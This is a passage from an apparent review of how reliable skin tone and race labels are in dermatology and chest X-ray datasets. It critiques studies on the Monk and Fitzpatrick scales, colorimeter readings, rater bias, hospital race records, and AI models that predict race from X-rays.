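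The team also collected crowd labels through an app run by Centaur Labs, where 1,327 people estimated FST in 2,404 dermoscopic images after a tutorial and practice rounds with feedback. The reference was clinical FST, which a dermatologist had assigned from the patient's description of how they burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen. The crowd's label matched the reference in 55.8% of cases. Agreement was highest for type VI (79.6%) and type I (74.2%), and lowest for type IV (36.1%) and type II (46.3%).

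Some of that pattern comes from the scale, because raters can mistake type VI only for a lighter type but can mistake type IV for a lighter or darker one. Some of the mismatch may reflect different evidence rather than error, because the crowd judged a magnified patch of skin and the dermatologist judged a description of sunburn.

### The range of measured colours in each category

A useful skin colour label should put people with similar skin in the same category. The New York team checked whether skin sites with the same label had similar lightness and yellowness readings on the colorimeter. One of their measures, the Davies–Bouldin index, divides the scatter within categories by the distance between the categories' average colours, so lower is better. It was 2.70 for MST, 7.59 for Pantone and 10.59 for clinical FST. Their other measure, the silhouette index, was near zero for all three,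 which means that a typical site was about as close in colour to sites in a neighbouring category as to sites in its own.

MST agreed best with measured skin colour, but the comparison favoured it. Raters chose an MST shade for each site separately, while the researchers applied each patient's single FST to every site, from the forehead to the sole. Skin colour varies over the body, so a single label per person was bound to match the measurements less closely. The result is good evidence that clinical FST is a poor record of skin colour, but it provides little evidence about estimated FST, the kind that most image datasets contain.

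*Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (Lipnick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap with a much larger study of 789 adults in San Francisco, most of them in intensive care. Research staff rated their foreheads in person on MST and on a six-colour Fitzpatrick chart of the sort found online. They also measured the foreheads with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light the skin reflects at each wavelength. The table below gives the measured ITA for the people at each MST shade.

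| MST shade | Median ITA | Middle half of people | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50° | 44° to 56° | 38° to 62° |
| 2 | 43° | 39° to 49° | 27° to 57° |
| 3 | 41° | 36° to 48° | 7° to 59° |
| 4 | 33° | 28° to 39° | −32° to 53° |
| 5 | 25° | 17° to 30° | −11° to 48° |
| 6 | 13° | 4° to 20° | −26° to 41° |
| 7 | −13° | −23° to −6° | −44° to 13° |
| 8 | −44° | −55° to −29° | −70° to −8° |
| 9 | −58° | −63° to −42° | −76° to −26° |
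| 10 | −73° | −73° to −72° | −73° to −72° |

Median individual typology angle (ITA) falls steadily as Monk Skin Tone (MST) shades get darker, so MST puts groups of people in the right order. But the shade is a poor guide to an individual's measured skin colour, because someone at shade 4 could be in any of the usual ITA bands from light to dark.

The steps are also very uneven. Shades 2 and 3 are about 2° apart at the median, while shades 7 and 8 are about 31° apart, roughly twice the width of the whole "light" band. Raters who agree within one step have therefore chosen practically the same colour if they picked 2 and 3, but quite different colours if they picked 7 and 8.

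These differences change how many people count as dark-skinned. Of the San Francisco participants, 26% were dark by the Fitzpatrick chart (types V and VI), 16% by MST (shades 8 to 10) and 14% by the spectrophotometer (ITA below −30°). Only 51% of the people labelled V or VI had an ITA below −30°, compared with 77% of those at MST 8 to 10. If the spectrophotometer is taken as the truth, these percentages are the predictive values of the two "dark" labels. Lipnick and colleagues think the −30° cut-off is too lenient, since about half the people below it were also below −50°. The count also depends on where the skin is measured, as 13.6% of participants were below −30° on the forehead but only 5.1% on the inner upper arm.

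Raters can agree closely on skin tone labels even when the measured colours of those labels overlap. In *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, by Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues, trained investigators rated 517 dermatology patients in the Netherlands, and the patients then rated themselves without knowing the investigator's answer. Quadratic-weighted kappa between the two ratings was 0.91 on the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale and 0.76 on the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) scale. But when the team grouped the MST shades as 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, the middle group's measured colours overlapped by 67% with the lighter group's and by 63% with the darker group's. The average standard deviation of individual typology angle (ITA) within a category was nearly the same on both scales, at 11.8° for MST and 13.7° for FST.

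The Dutch patients agreed with the investigators far more closely than the San Francisco veterans agreed with the annotators who rated their pictures. In the Netherlands, patients and investigators looked at the same arm in the same room, which probably explains much of the difference.

Some of the trouble with MST may come from its palette. The colour codes in Monk, in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, give shades 1 to 5 a lightness (L*) above 77, and shades 9 and 10 an L* of about 21 and 15. When a US laboratory measured more than 1,700 volunteers for a study described below, their skin ranged from about 30 to 70. Only shades 6, 7 and 8 fall within that range. *Are you represented?*, an independent comparison with a spectrophotometer in 87 volunteers, also concludes that only three of the ten MST groups represent real skin. People use the other shades anyway, so they must be treating the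 palette largely as a ranking from light to dark. This means the colour of an MST swatch can't be used as the physical colour of skin given that label.

*Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* (Martin, Zaman and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler palette of nine colours. In Arizona, 188 people matched their inner arm to one of the colours, and their choices correlated at 0.81 with measured melanin. But only 1.6% of them chose any of the three darkest colours, so the study offers almost no evidence about how well the palette works for dark skin.

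### Instruments that disagree

All these comparisons assume that the instrument is accurate, which is not always true. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people twice with each of two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Each device gave nearly the same reading both times (ICC 0.989 and 0.966), and the two sets of ITA values correlated at 0.91. But the Nix readings averaged 36° lower, which means darker skin. One participant who reported having type I skin, the lightest type, got an ITA of −32° from the Nix, which is in the dark band. Nine people had ITA values below −50° on the Nix, compared with two on the Delfin.

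The error is probably in the Nix readings. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues cite earlier reports that the Nix reads too dark, and in San Francisco the Delfin's readings had the same distribution as those from a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer in 262 people. The New York team also used a Delfin. Still, the team tested only one unit of each model, so a faulty unit could be the cause. The ICC of 0.98 for the colorimeter in New York shows that its readings are repeatable, but the Nix readings were repeatable too.

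### Race and other errors that raters share

The clearest evidence of a shared error comes from a laboratory that tests face recognition for the US Department of Homeland Security. For *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024), the laboratory measured the faces of eight people with a colorimeter and photographed each face with three cameras on the same day. Four of the people identified as Black and four as White. Each of 1,523 raters then saw one photograph of each person and picked a shade on a ten-step scale. Half used the Monk Skin Tone scale (MST), and the others used the laboratory's new Colorimetric Skin Tone scale (CST), built from 2,517 instrument readings of faces.

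After adjustment for measured skin lightness and hue, ratings were about two steps darker for Black subjects than for White subjects on both scales. On the MST scale, this gap equalled the effect of a 17.6-point difference in measured lightness (L*), which ranged over about 40 points among the laboratory's volunteers. The cameras did not cause the gap, since the lightness of the faces in the images did not differ by race in this way.

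In a separate experiment, 1,747 people rated their own skin. Race affected these ratings too, though less. On the MST scale, people who identified as White chose a shade 1.2 steps lighter than people with equally light skin who identified as Black. The next table compares these effects with the others the team measured.

| Comparison | Effect on MST | Effect on CST |
|---|---|---|
| Black subject instead of White, same measured colour | 2.1 steps darker | 2.2 steps darker |
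| White rater instead of Black | 0.3 darker | 0.3 darker |
| Darkest camera instead of lightest | 0.6 darker | 0.9 darker |
| Scale on a white background instead of grey (own skin) | 0.7 lighter | 1.1 lighter |
| One test location instead of the other (own skin) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The background effect is a familiar illusion in which a colour looks darker against bright surroundings, so people need a lighter swatch to match their skin on a white page. An annotation company could shift its labels by most of an MST step just by changing the background colour of its web page.

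The camera result is more encouraging because raters evidently noticed when a picture was underexposed and allowed for it. The same faces were about 23 L* points darker in images from the darkest camera than in images from the lightest, but their ratings differed only as much as they would for a real difference of 5 or 6 points. A program that reads the pixels directly would have treated the full 23 points as a difference in skin colour unless it had a built-in correction. Raters may correct less well in dermoscopic images, because a magnified patch of skin offers fewer clues about exposure than a portrait.

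Hiring more raters reduces random disagreement but not an error that everybody shares. For a given photograph, the expected squared error of the average of k ratings is:

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (variance of individual errors) / k

Suppose raters place a certain face one step too dark on average, and individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of one step. The typical error after averaging the ratings is then 1.4 steps with one rater, 1.1 with five and 1.0 with 250, because adding raters reduces only the random variation. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, each image had about 250 raters on each scale, and the difference between Black and White subjects remained.

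A diverse panel helps only with errors that differ between groups of raters. It can balance out the 0.3-step difference between Black and White raters, or the regional differences that Schumann and colleagues found. But Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all rated Black subjects as darker than White subjects with equally light skin, so no mix of them would have removed that gap.

Shared errors can make ratings look more reliable. If true shade has a variance of 2 and individual error a variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.80. If all raters also place the same half of the people one step too dark and the other half one step too light, and these errors are unrelated to true shade, the variance between people rises to 3 and the ICC to 0.86, although the ratings are less accurate. Both figures rise further if the people placed too dark are mostly those with darker skin. In the face experiment,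 ICCs on MST were 0.81 to 0.89, depending on the camera. Barrett and colleagues suspected that shared assumptions about race might explain why people agree more on portraits, and these results are consistent with that.

The average rating was below about 5 on the MST scale for every photograph of a White subject and above it for every photograph of a Black subject. An audit that split these eight people into light and dark groups at that point would have separated them exactly by race, but reported any difference between the groups as a difference in skin tone.

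These results come from only eight faces, however. Only two of the Black subjects had skin about as light as that of two White subjects, so the direct comparison rests on two pairs of people. For everyone else, the estimate depends on a statistical model that uses six numbers (a baseline and the effects of lightness, hue, colour strength, race and gender) to describe eight subjects. The 95% interval for the MST effect, 1.8 to 2.3 steps, is narrow because there were about 6,000 ratings, but it gives little idea of how much the effect would vary with other faces. One of the Black subjects might have had features or hair that made raters choose darker shades, and the estimated effect of race could include this.

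Chance features of these faces are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The self-ratings show a bias in the same direction and come from many more people, and Cook and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which perceived race changed how light people thought a greyscale face was. The direction of the bias therefore seems well supported, but its size could easily be one step or three. The team also did not test pictures without faces. The bias may well be smaller for close-ups of moles, which give raters fewer clues to the patient's race.

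### A melanoma classifier under two scales

The New York researchers also tested which label better reveals unequal performance. They ran a leading melanoma classifier, ADAE, on 587 dermoscopic images of lesions. ADAE scores each image from 0 to 100%, where higher means more likely to be melanoma. They presumed all the lesions were benign, because a dermatologist had just examined every patient and suspicious lesions had already gone for biopsy. Ideally, the scores would have been low for everyone.

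*Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compares the scores of each pair of groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions. If 80% of one group's images score below some value and only 50% of another's do, the KS statistic is at least 0.30. Scores were similar across FST except for type VI, and similar across MST except for shades 8 and 9, which had higher average scores. The KS statistic also rose faster on MST than on FST as groups got further apart. The paper takes this as a sign that MST may be the more sensitive label for fairness tests, but calls for further validation.

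Group sizes could produce much of that pattern. Each Fitzpatrick type had 91 to 110 images, but MST 8 had only 27 and MST 9 only 11, and small samples differ more by chance. If skin colour had no effect on the classifier's scores, the KS statistic would still average about 0.12 between types I and VI (92 and 99 images) and about 0.28 between MST shades 1 and 9 (53 and 11 images). It would average about 0.17 between neighbouring MST shades, because most of those groups are bigger. The statistic would therefore rise with distance on MST and stay flat on FST.

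The images also aren't independent, because the team photographed up to 13 lesions per patient. The 11 images at shade 9 could all come from one or two people. If one of those people had unusual moles, the classifier's scores at shade 9 would reflect those moles.

A real difference is still plausible. The higher scores at shades 8 and 9 rest on 38 images, not just 11, and type VI stood out on the Fitzpatrick scale. Since 99 images were type VI, at least 61 of them had an MST shade of 7 or lighter. If the classifier has trouble only with the darkest skin, including those lighter images in type VI would make the problem look smaller. That is a good argument for a label with more detail at the dark end, and it applies equally to colorimeter readings or any other scale that separates very dark skin from the rest.

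A larger difference between groups doesn't by itself mean that a label is more accurate. MST also had an advantage because it described the skin around each lesion, while FST described the patient. None of the lesions was a known melanoma, so the analysis can suggest that dark-skinned patients might get more false alarms, but it can't show whether the classifier misses more cancers in dark skin.

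Memorial Sloan Kettering has released the data as the *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, with 4,879 dermoscopic images and all four kinds of label, so anyone can test these explanations. A fairer comparison would merge the MST shades into six groups similar in size to the Fitzpatrick groups, and count patients instead of images when calculating the result expected by chance.

### Perceived or measured colour

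The two-step difference between Black and White subjects is an error only if the label is supposed to record physical colour. MST is meant to record perceived colour, and by that standard the raters were correct. If people see a Black patient as darker than a White patient with the same measured skin colour, they may also treat the two differently, and colorimeter readings would not explain the difference.

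Social scientists have long studied perceived skin colour. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026), a study of African American siblings between 1870 and 1940, describes perceived race and skin tone as flexible and dependent on who is looking. It cites survey data from the early 1990s in which White interviewers rated Black respondents' skin as darker than Black interviewers did. The pattern reversed for White respondents. An average over a balanced panel of raters may therefore be the wrong measure of how a White doctor sees a Black patient.

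The case for measured colour is strongest for devices that shine light through or onto the skin. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through a finger, and melanin absorbs some of that light regardless of the patient's perceived race. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* therefore recommends using colour charts to recruit a varied group of participants, but instrument measurements of skin colour to validate the device. If chart ratings were off by two steps in a way that depended on race, it would be very hard to work out how melanin affects the oximeter's readings.

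Measured skin lightness can also matter for how people are treated socially. *Variation in Skin Red and Yellow Undertone* (Branigan, Nunez and colleagues, 2023) found that lightness predicted how much discrimination people expected in various social settings more strongly and consistently than redness or yellowness did. Measurements can therefore be useful for social questions, though they leave out anything observers' perceptions add.

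Monk argues for collecting both ratings and measurements of skin colour, since each may pick up a different cause of unequal results. This seems best for image models, which can fail for both optical and social reasons. With both labels, researchers could compare patients with the same measured colour whom raters place in different groups. If a model is less accurate for one of those groups, skin colour can't be the whole explanation.

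Such a test needs patients whose measured skin colour is atypical for their race, but the datasets with good measurements include few of them. In the New York study, every patient of type I, II or III was White, and 17 of the 21 patients of type V or VI were Black.

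## How reliable race labels are

No instrument can measure race, so researchers check race labels by asking several observers to label the same people, or by comparing hospital records with what patients say. The labels are usually reliable for Black and White patients, but often not for Hispanic patients, multiracial patients or smaller groups. Labels in radiology datasets are harder to check because people can't see race in an X-ray.

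### Race judged by looking

*Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011) used the records of an orthodontist in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Each record held the patient's name and address, photographs of the face from the front and side, and pictures of the teeth. Neither the patients nor the orthodontist had noted anyone's race, so the study could measure how often observers agreed but not how often they were right.

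Eight students and staff members from a university anthropology department labelled the race of 1,919 patients, with at least two observers per patient. The observers had no training for the task and could choose one race, several or none. The list of races included Hispanic, which most people in New Mexico consider a race.

For 1,521 of the patients, each observer chose only one race, and the paper's counts imply that they agreed about 94% of the time. When one observer labelled a patient African American, the other agreed 96% of the time, compared with 94% for European American and 75% for Native American. When one observer chose Native American, the other chose Hispanic 21% of the time, which Edgar and colleagues attribute to the mixed Native American and European ancestry of most Hispanic New Mexicans.

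Those figures leave out about one patient in five, for whom at least one observer chose more than one race. Agreement on these patients was only 66%, much lower than for the rest.

The observers also marked which details had helped them decide. They agreed most often that the patient's name had helped, especially for Asian and Hispanic patients. An address helped only with Native American patients, because it could be a pueblo. Facial features and hair seemed to be the main clues for African American patients, but there were only 48 of them, so the estimates are very uncertain. People labelled European American were the only group for whom observers reliably agreed that skin colour was informative. The observers could evidently infer little about race from skin colour alone, beyond whether someone was European American, although perceived race does change how dark a face looks to people.

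The patient's name, which a hospital clerk usually sees, is the most useful clue for identifying Asian and Hispanic patients. Someone labelling photographs without names would lack it, so agreement on those groups would probably be lower in an image dataset than it was here.

The study can't show how much an observer's own background matters, because seven of the eight observers identified as European American and the eighth as both African American and European American. The paper's test for differences between observers (p = 1.00) could not have found any, because it compared each observer's average share of labels across five categories. Those shares add up to 100%, so the average is a fifth for every observer. One observer labelled 91% of patients European American and 5% Hispanic, while another gave each label to 45%. They rated different sets of patients, so some of that gap may reflect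 real differences between the patients. Edgar and colleagues also cite evidence that people process faces of their own race differently from other faces, and that contact with other groups can change how they look at faces.

What observers know about a person can also influence the race they record. Edgar and colleagues cite a comparison of death certificates with relatives' answers about race. The odds that a certificate classified someone as Native American were 2.9 times higher if the person had died of cirrhosis, and the odds of an African American label were 2.4 times higher for homicide victims. Because such errors are linked to the person's illness or injury, they are a bigger problem for a medical fairness test than random clerical errors.

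### How a label gets into a hospital record

*Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (Proumen, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes how a teaching hospital in Syracuse, New York, usually records race. A registration clerk asks for the patient's race and types the answer into the record. This works only if the clerk remembers to ask and feels comfortable doing so, and the patient is willing and well enough to answer.

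In *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025) mention that a review at their own hospital, Children's Mercy in Kansas City, found that staff sometimes assumed a patient's identity to avoid asking an awkward question. Staff there enter race when a child first comes to the hospital, so a scan taken years later may carry a label that nobody has checked since.

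The form's design can also make race labels less reliable. The Kansas City record had separate fields for "Ethnicity", "Race" and "Nationality". "Ethnicity" offered only a Hispanic option, and "Nationality" was an optional field meant for ethnic background, not legal nationality. To record two races, a clerk had to choose "multiracial" and type the races into a box. Edgar and colleagues cite a study of community clinics in which agreement between two sets of patient records ranged from 74% to 95% across clinics. The researchers mainly blamed the forms, which offered from 10 to 39 labels.

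Race labels can also be missing. When the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) switched from observing patients' race to asking about it, the share of patients without a usable entry rose from 45% in 2002 to 61% in 2004. Early problems with the new method may explain some of the increase, but a hospital can still end up with fewer labels after making them more accurate.

### The Veterans Affairs comparison

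*Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* (Sohn, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) is the largest comparison of observer-assigned with self-identified race. It was possible because the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) changed how it recorded race. Until 2003, a VA clerk or clinician entered the race they perceived. The new system asked patients, and recorded whether each entry came from the patient, a proxy or an observer. The study identified 988,277 people who had both an old label from 1997 to 2002 and a 2004 entry coded as self-identified.

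Each row below shows how people with a given old label identified themselves in 2004. The last column gives the label's sensitivity, the share of people in a self-identified group whom staff had labelled correctly. The table treats Hispanic White and Hispanic Black patients as one group.

| Old label from staff | People | White | African American | Hispanic | American Indian or Alaska Native | Asian or Pacific Islander | Sensitivity |
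|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 735,301 | 96.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| African American | 177,254 | 4.6% | 94.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 94.0% |
| Hispanic | 46,034 | 17.8% | 1.8% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 86.0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 2,272 | 41.2% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 48.4% | 2.2% | 31.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 5,291 | 9.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 35.3% |

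The African American label was reliable on both measures. Staff had given it to 94.0% of the people who identified as African American, and 94.1% of the people with the label identified that way (the label's predictive value).

Both figures were poor for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Staff had labelled 58% of them White. They had also labelled 937 White patients American Indian or Alaska Native. That was only about one in 780 White patients, but the group was so small that these 937 made up 41% of everyone with the label.

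The Asian or Pacific Islander label was usually correct for people who had it, but about two in three people in the group didn't have it, and staff had labelled nearly half of them White. A fairness test using this label would measure accuracy mainly on the Asian and Pacific Islander patients whom staff had recognised as such, and they may not be typical of the group.

Overall, the old and new entries matched for 95.1% of people, and Sohn and colleagues conclude that researchers can combine them to study trends without serious bias. That seems fair for comparisons between Black and White patients, who made up 94% of the people in the table, but the overall rate is almost no guide to how often entries matched in the smaller groups.

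Merging the small groups barely helped. Sensitivity was still 35.0% when American Indian, Alaska Native, Asian and Pacific Islander patients were in one category, and 73.7% when every group except White and African American was merged. Merging removes only errors between the groups being merged, and 85% of the errors in this comparison were between White and some other group.

Despite the large sample, the results have limited generality. Only 28% of people with an old label had both entries, and 95% of those who did were men. The table also leaves out 7,347 people who reported more than one race, because the old system had no category for them. The Asian or Pacific Islander figure depends heavily on which reference the labels are compared with. Sohn and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared the VA's old labels with veterans' survey answers and found agreement of 75.5% for Asian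 patients and 69.6% for Pacific Islanders, about twice the 35.3% found here. Either different people answered or the 2004 entries for this group also contained errors.

### Hispanic and multiracial patients

Newer studies are much smaller, but they include the people the VA table omits. Cowden and colleagues surveyed caregivers of 561 patients at four sites of the Kansas City children's hospital in 2021 and 2022 and compared their answers with the patients' records. Overall agreement was 76.8% in the paper's results section and 74.6% in its abstract. The difference probably comes from how the researchers counted 17 patients whose records had no usable entry.

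Nearly all the errors involved children with more than one identity. The survey found 150 of these children (27%), while the record listed 63. The next table gives the record's sensitivity for the three largest groups.

| Identity in the survey | Children with only this identity | Children with this and another identity |
|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 97.6% | 54.8% |
| Hispanic | 94.0% | 33.3% |
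| White | 95.7% | 33.0% |

In the survey, caregivers identified 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, always together with another identity. The record listed American Indian or Alaska Native identity for only six.

Part of the mismatch arises because families were asked different questions, not because clerks made mistakes. After each question about race or Hispanic identity, the interviewers asked whether the family used any other words for the child's heritage, background or ancestry. That invites people to mention a grandparent's origin that they might leave out at a reception desk. Cowden and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the design of the questions and the record.

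Proumen and colleagues avoided that problem by offering patients in Syracuse the same options as the record. The recorded race was still wrong for 13% of their 117 patients, including all of the roughly eight who chose more than one race. The software allowed clerks to enter several races, but the researchers suspect that some clerks didn't know this. Patients may also have felt they had to pick the race that fitted best. Because only about eight patients chose more than one race, the true error rate for multiracial patients could be well below 100%, but it is unlikely to be low.

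Race labels for Hispanic patients have a different problem, because many US forms ask about Hispanic ethnicity and race separately. *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation* (Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues, 2016) compared hospital records with questionnaires from 280 participants in two studies at the US National Institutes of Health. The records identified Hispanic participants quite well, but listed only 7 of them as White, while 55 described themselves that way. Most of the others were placed in a group that combined "other" and "unknown". Among non-Hispanic participants, the totals for White were almost identical, at 86 and 84. Many Hispanic people regard being Hispanic as their race, so clerks and patients may not know what to enter in the race field.

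Even two self-reports can disagree if the forms differ. Edgar and colleagues describe a comparison of two sets of race data for the same people in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Medicare obtained one set from Social Security and the other from its own survey. People reported their own race in both, but the two organisations used different codes. The Social Security data were accurate for over 95% of White and Black people, but identified only 54.0% of Asian people, 35.7% of Hispanic people and 20.6% of Native Americans.

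Labels for Black patients aren't always accurate either. Hudson, van Staden and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, cite a study in which only 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black were recorded as Black. That is far below the VA's 94.0%, so a hospital can't assume that another's error rates apply to its own records.

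### Self-identification as the reference

All these comparisons treat the patient's answer as correct. Sohn and colleagues call it "accurate by definition", because federal standards treat race as a social category. If the aim is to record identity, patients are probably the best source, because they know their own family and how they see themselves, while an observer relies on appearance, name and perhaps accent.

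Self-identified race seems stable over short periods, since in 2004 only about 5,200 VA patients had conflicting self-identified entries, compared with 1.9 million who had a usable one. Over several years, people change their answers more often. Hudson and colleagues cite an analysis of five surveys that asked the same American adults about their race twice, years apart.

| First answer | Gave a different answer later |
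|---|---|
| White | 4% |
| Black | 4% |
| Asian | 12% |
| Hispanic | 20% |
| Mixed race | 52% |
| Other | 73% |

The groups whose answers about race change most are also among those with the most apparent errors in hospital records. If a patient chose one category at registration and another in a survey ten years later, a comparison would count the record as wrong, even if the clerk had recorded the first answer correctly. Studies that compare old entries with new answers therefore probably exaggerate clerical error for Hispanic, multiracial and "other" patients. The exaggeration is probably smaller for Black and White patients, whose answers change much less.

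An adult usually reports a child's race, and the child might give a different answer. In a Kansas City survey, 10 of 106 teenagers were unsure of their racial or ethnic identity. Among the other 96, caregivers gave a different answer in 18 cases. Many of these differences were small, as when a teenager said "Mexican" and the caregiver added "Hispanic", but caregivers occasionally named an identity the teenager hadn't known about.

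The setting may also affect how people report their race. In 2004, only 0.7% of VA patients with self-identified race reported more than one race, while an earlier national survey had found 3.2% among users of VA healthcare. Sohn and colleagues suggest that multiracial people may be more reluctant to report their race in hospital. If so, even a dataset with genuinely self-identified labels would undercount them.

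### Race fields in chest X-ray datasets

Researchers who test chest X-ray models by race rely heavily on two public datasets, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used six chest X-ray datasets, of which only these two recorded race.

Papers often call the labels in both datasets self-reported. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) describes them as "self-reported racial identity", and *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) uses similar wording. The datasets' own descriptions of the fields offer little support for the claim that the labels are self-reported.

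Race labels for MIMIC-CXR come from MIMIC-IV, a linked database of hospital records. According to the MIMIC documentation, the entries come from the hospital's system for admissions, discharges and transfers, and staff record them anew for each stay. The documentation doesn't specify whether the patient, a relative or a clerk supplied the answer. The field is called "race" in the list of columns but "ethnicity" in the explanation underneath. The admissions table has no column for the source of the entry, so users can't pick out the self-identified labels as Sohn and colleagues did with the VA's codes. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, argues more generally that MIMIC-IV needs fuller documentation of who and what its data represent.

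CheXpert appeared in 2019 without race labels, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data for fairness research, still listed only sex and age as CheXpert's sensitive features. Race labels became widely available later, most fully in an expanded release described in *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). Its demographics section lists race and ethnicity as separate fields but doesn't explain how the hospital collected them. It dates the insurance entries to February 2024, while the X-rays are from 2002 to 2017. If the race entries are equally recent, some patients' labels may be many years newer than their images.

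The hospitals have not published how their staff obtained the race labels in either dataset, so "recorded race" is the accurate term for now. Some, perhaps most, of the labels may well be self-reported.

#### Unknown race and merged categories

Many patients have no usable race entry. Ma and colleagues report race as "unknown" for 28.2% of their CheXpert data. Researchers can put these patients in a merged category or drop them, which shrinks the dataset and may change its mix of illnesses.

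*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) divides the images into White, Black and Other. The Other group makes up 23.7% of MIMIC-CXR and 38.2% of CheXpert. The three shares add up to 100% in each dataset, so Other must include patients of unknown race as well as Asian patients and all remaining groups. If the two papers counted CheXpert in similar ways, nearly three quarters of its Other group are patients with no recorded race, and a model's accuracy on that group would show very little about how well it performs for any racial minority.

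The merged group can also differ medically from the rest. In MIMIC-CXR, 49.9% of the Other images had the label "No Finding", compared with 34.6% for White patients and 44.3% for Black patients. This may be because race comes from admission records, so people who had an X-ray but were never ill enough to be admitted may have no race entry and end up in Other. A gap between White and Other patients could then partly reflect differences between admitted and non-admitted patients.

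Other researchers use just two groups. *FairREAD* (2024) classifies all CheXpert patients as White or Non-white "for simplicity", and *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same split. This gives large groups, but the VA results suggest it is a poor way to reduce label error, since most errors there were between White and another group. It also doesn't settle how to classify patients whose race is unknown.

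A Hispanic patient's group label can depend on the dataset. Lotfinia and colleagues compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, and all 552 Hispanic patients in their test data came from MIMIC-CXR. Stanford's CheXpert may also include Hispanic patients, but the researchers took its labels from the race field, and CheXpert Plus records ethnicity separately. A Hispanic patient who also identified as White could therefore count as Hispanic in MIMIC-CXR and White in CheXpert. The team tested each hospital separately as well as together.

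#### Conflicting entries for one patient

MIMIC-IV stores race for each hospital stay, so one patient can have several labels. According to the documentation for an older version of MIMIC, demographic entries sometimes changed between admissions, which was reasonable for marital status or religion but less so for ethnicity.

Healthcare Innovation's *Study: ED Race/Ethnicity Data Quality Needs Improvement* describes an analysis of more than half a million people who made at least two emergency visits at 42 Michigan hospitals between 2018 and 2021. Among those who returned to the same hospital or health system, 1.7% of adults and 7% of children had their race or ethnicity recorded differently across visits.

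A low rate of conflict between a patient's race labels is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because staff may have copied a wrong label from one record to the next. Copying can also distort the usual way of settling conflicts, which is to use the most frequent label. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for MIMIC patients, using the race recorded most often across each patient's admissions. This works well if staff asked the patient every time. But if a clerk guessed wrong at the first visit and staff copied the guess at the next two, the method would keep the wrong label even if someone asked the patient at the fourth.

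### Predicting race from X-rays

A research team that distrusts the labels on skin photographs can hire people to produce new ones, but it can't do this with X-rays. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021; often cited under Judy Gichoya, first author of the journal version) state in *Reading Race* that radiologists can't identify a patient's race from medical images. They treat this as established and don't report testing radiologists, but they know of no reliable sign of race that a radiologist could look for.

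AI models, however, predict recorded race very well. The team trained standard image models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University Hospital. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When models were tested at the hospital that supplied their training images, the AUC for Black patients ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 across hospitals and models. At a different hospital, it was 0.96 to 0.98. Models for chest CT and neck X-rays also scored above 0.9.

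The researchers tested several explanations for how the models predict race, but none accounted for it. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance in CheXpert (0.55), and so did breast density in mammograms (0.54). The diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached at most 0.61. Models still scored 0.94 to 0.96 after the team dimmed the brightest parts of the image to hide bone density. When the researchers filtered out the large-scale structure of the X-rays, the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise the images as X-rays, but a model could still predict race from them.

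A model can learn to encode race without being trained to predict it. Researchers took a model trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, kept its image features fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the original model used race in its diagnoses, but it could have done so without a radiologist noticing. Comparing results by racial group may be the only way to detect the problem, which makes reliable race labels more important.

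The high AUCs also provide indirect evidence about the labels themselves. Suppose a model separates Black patients from everyone else perfectly, but some labels are wrong at random. When researchers score the model against those labels, the errors count against it, and the best AUC it can achieve is:

highest AUC = (predictive value of "Black" + predictive value of "not Black") / 2

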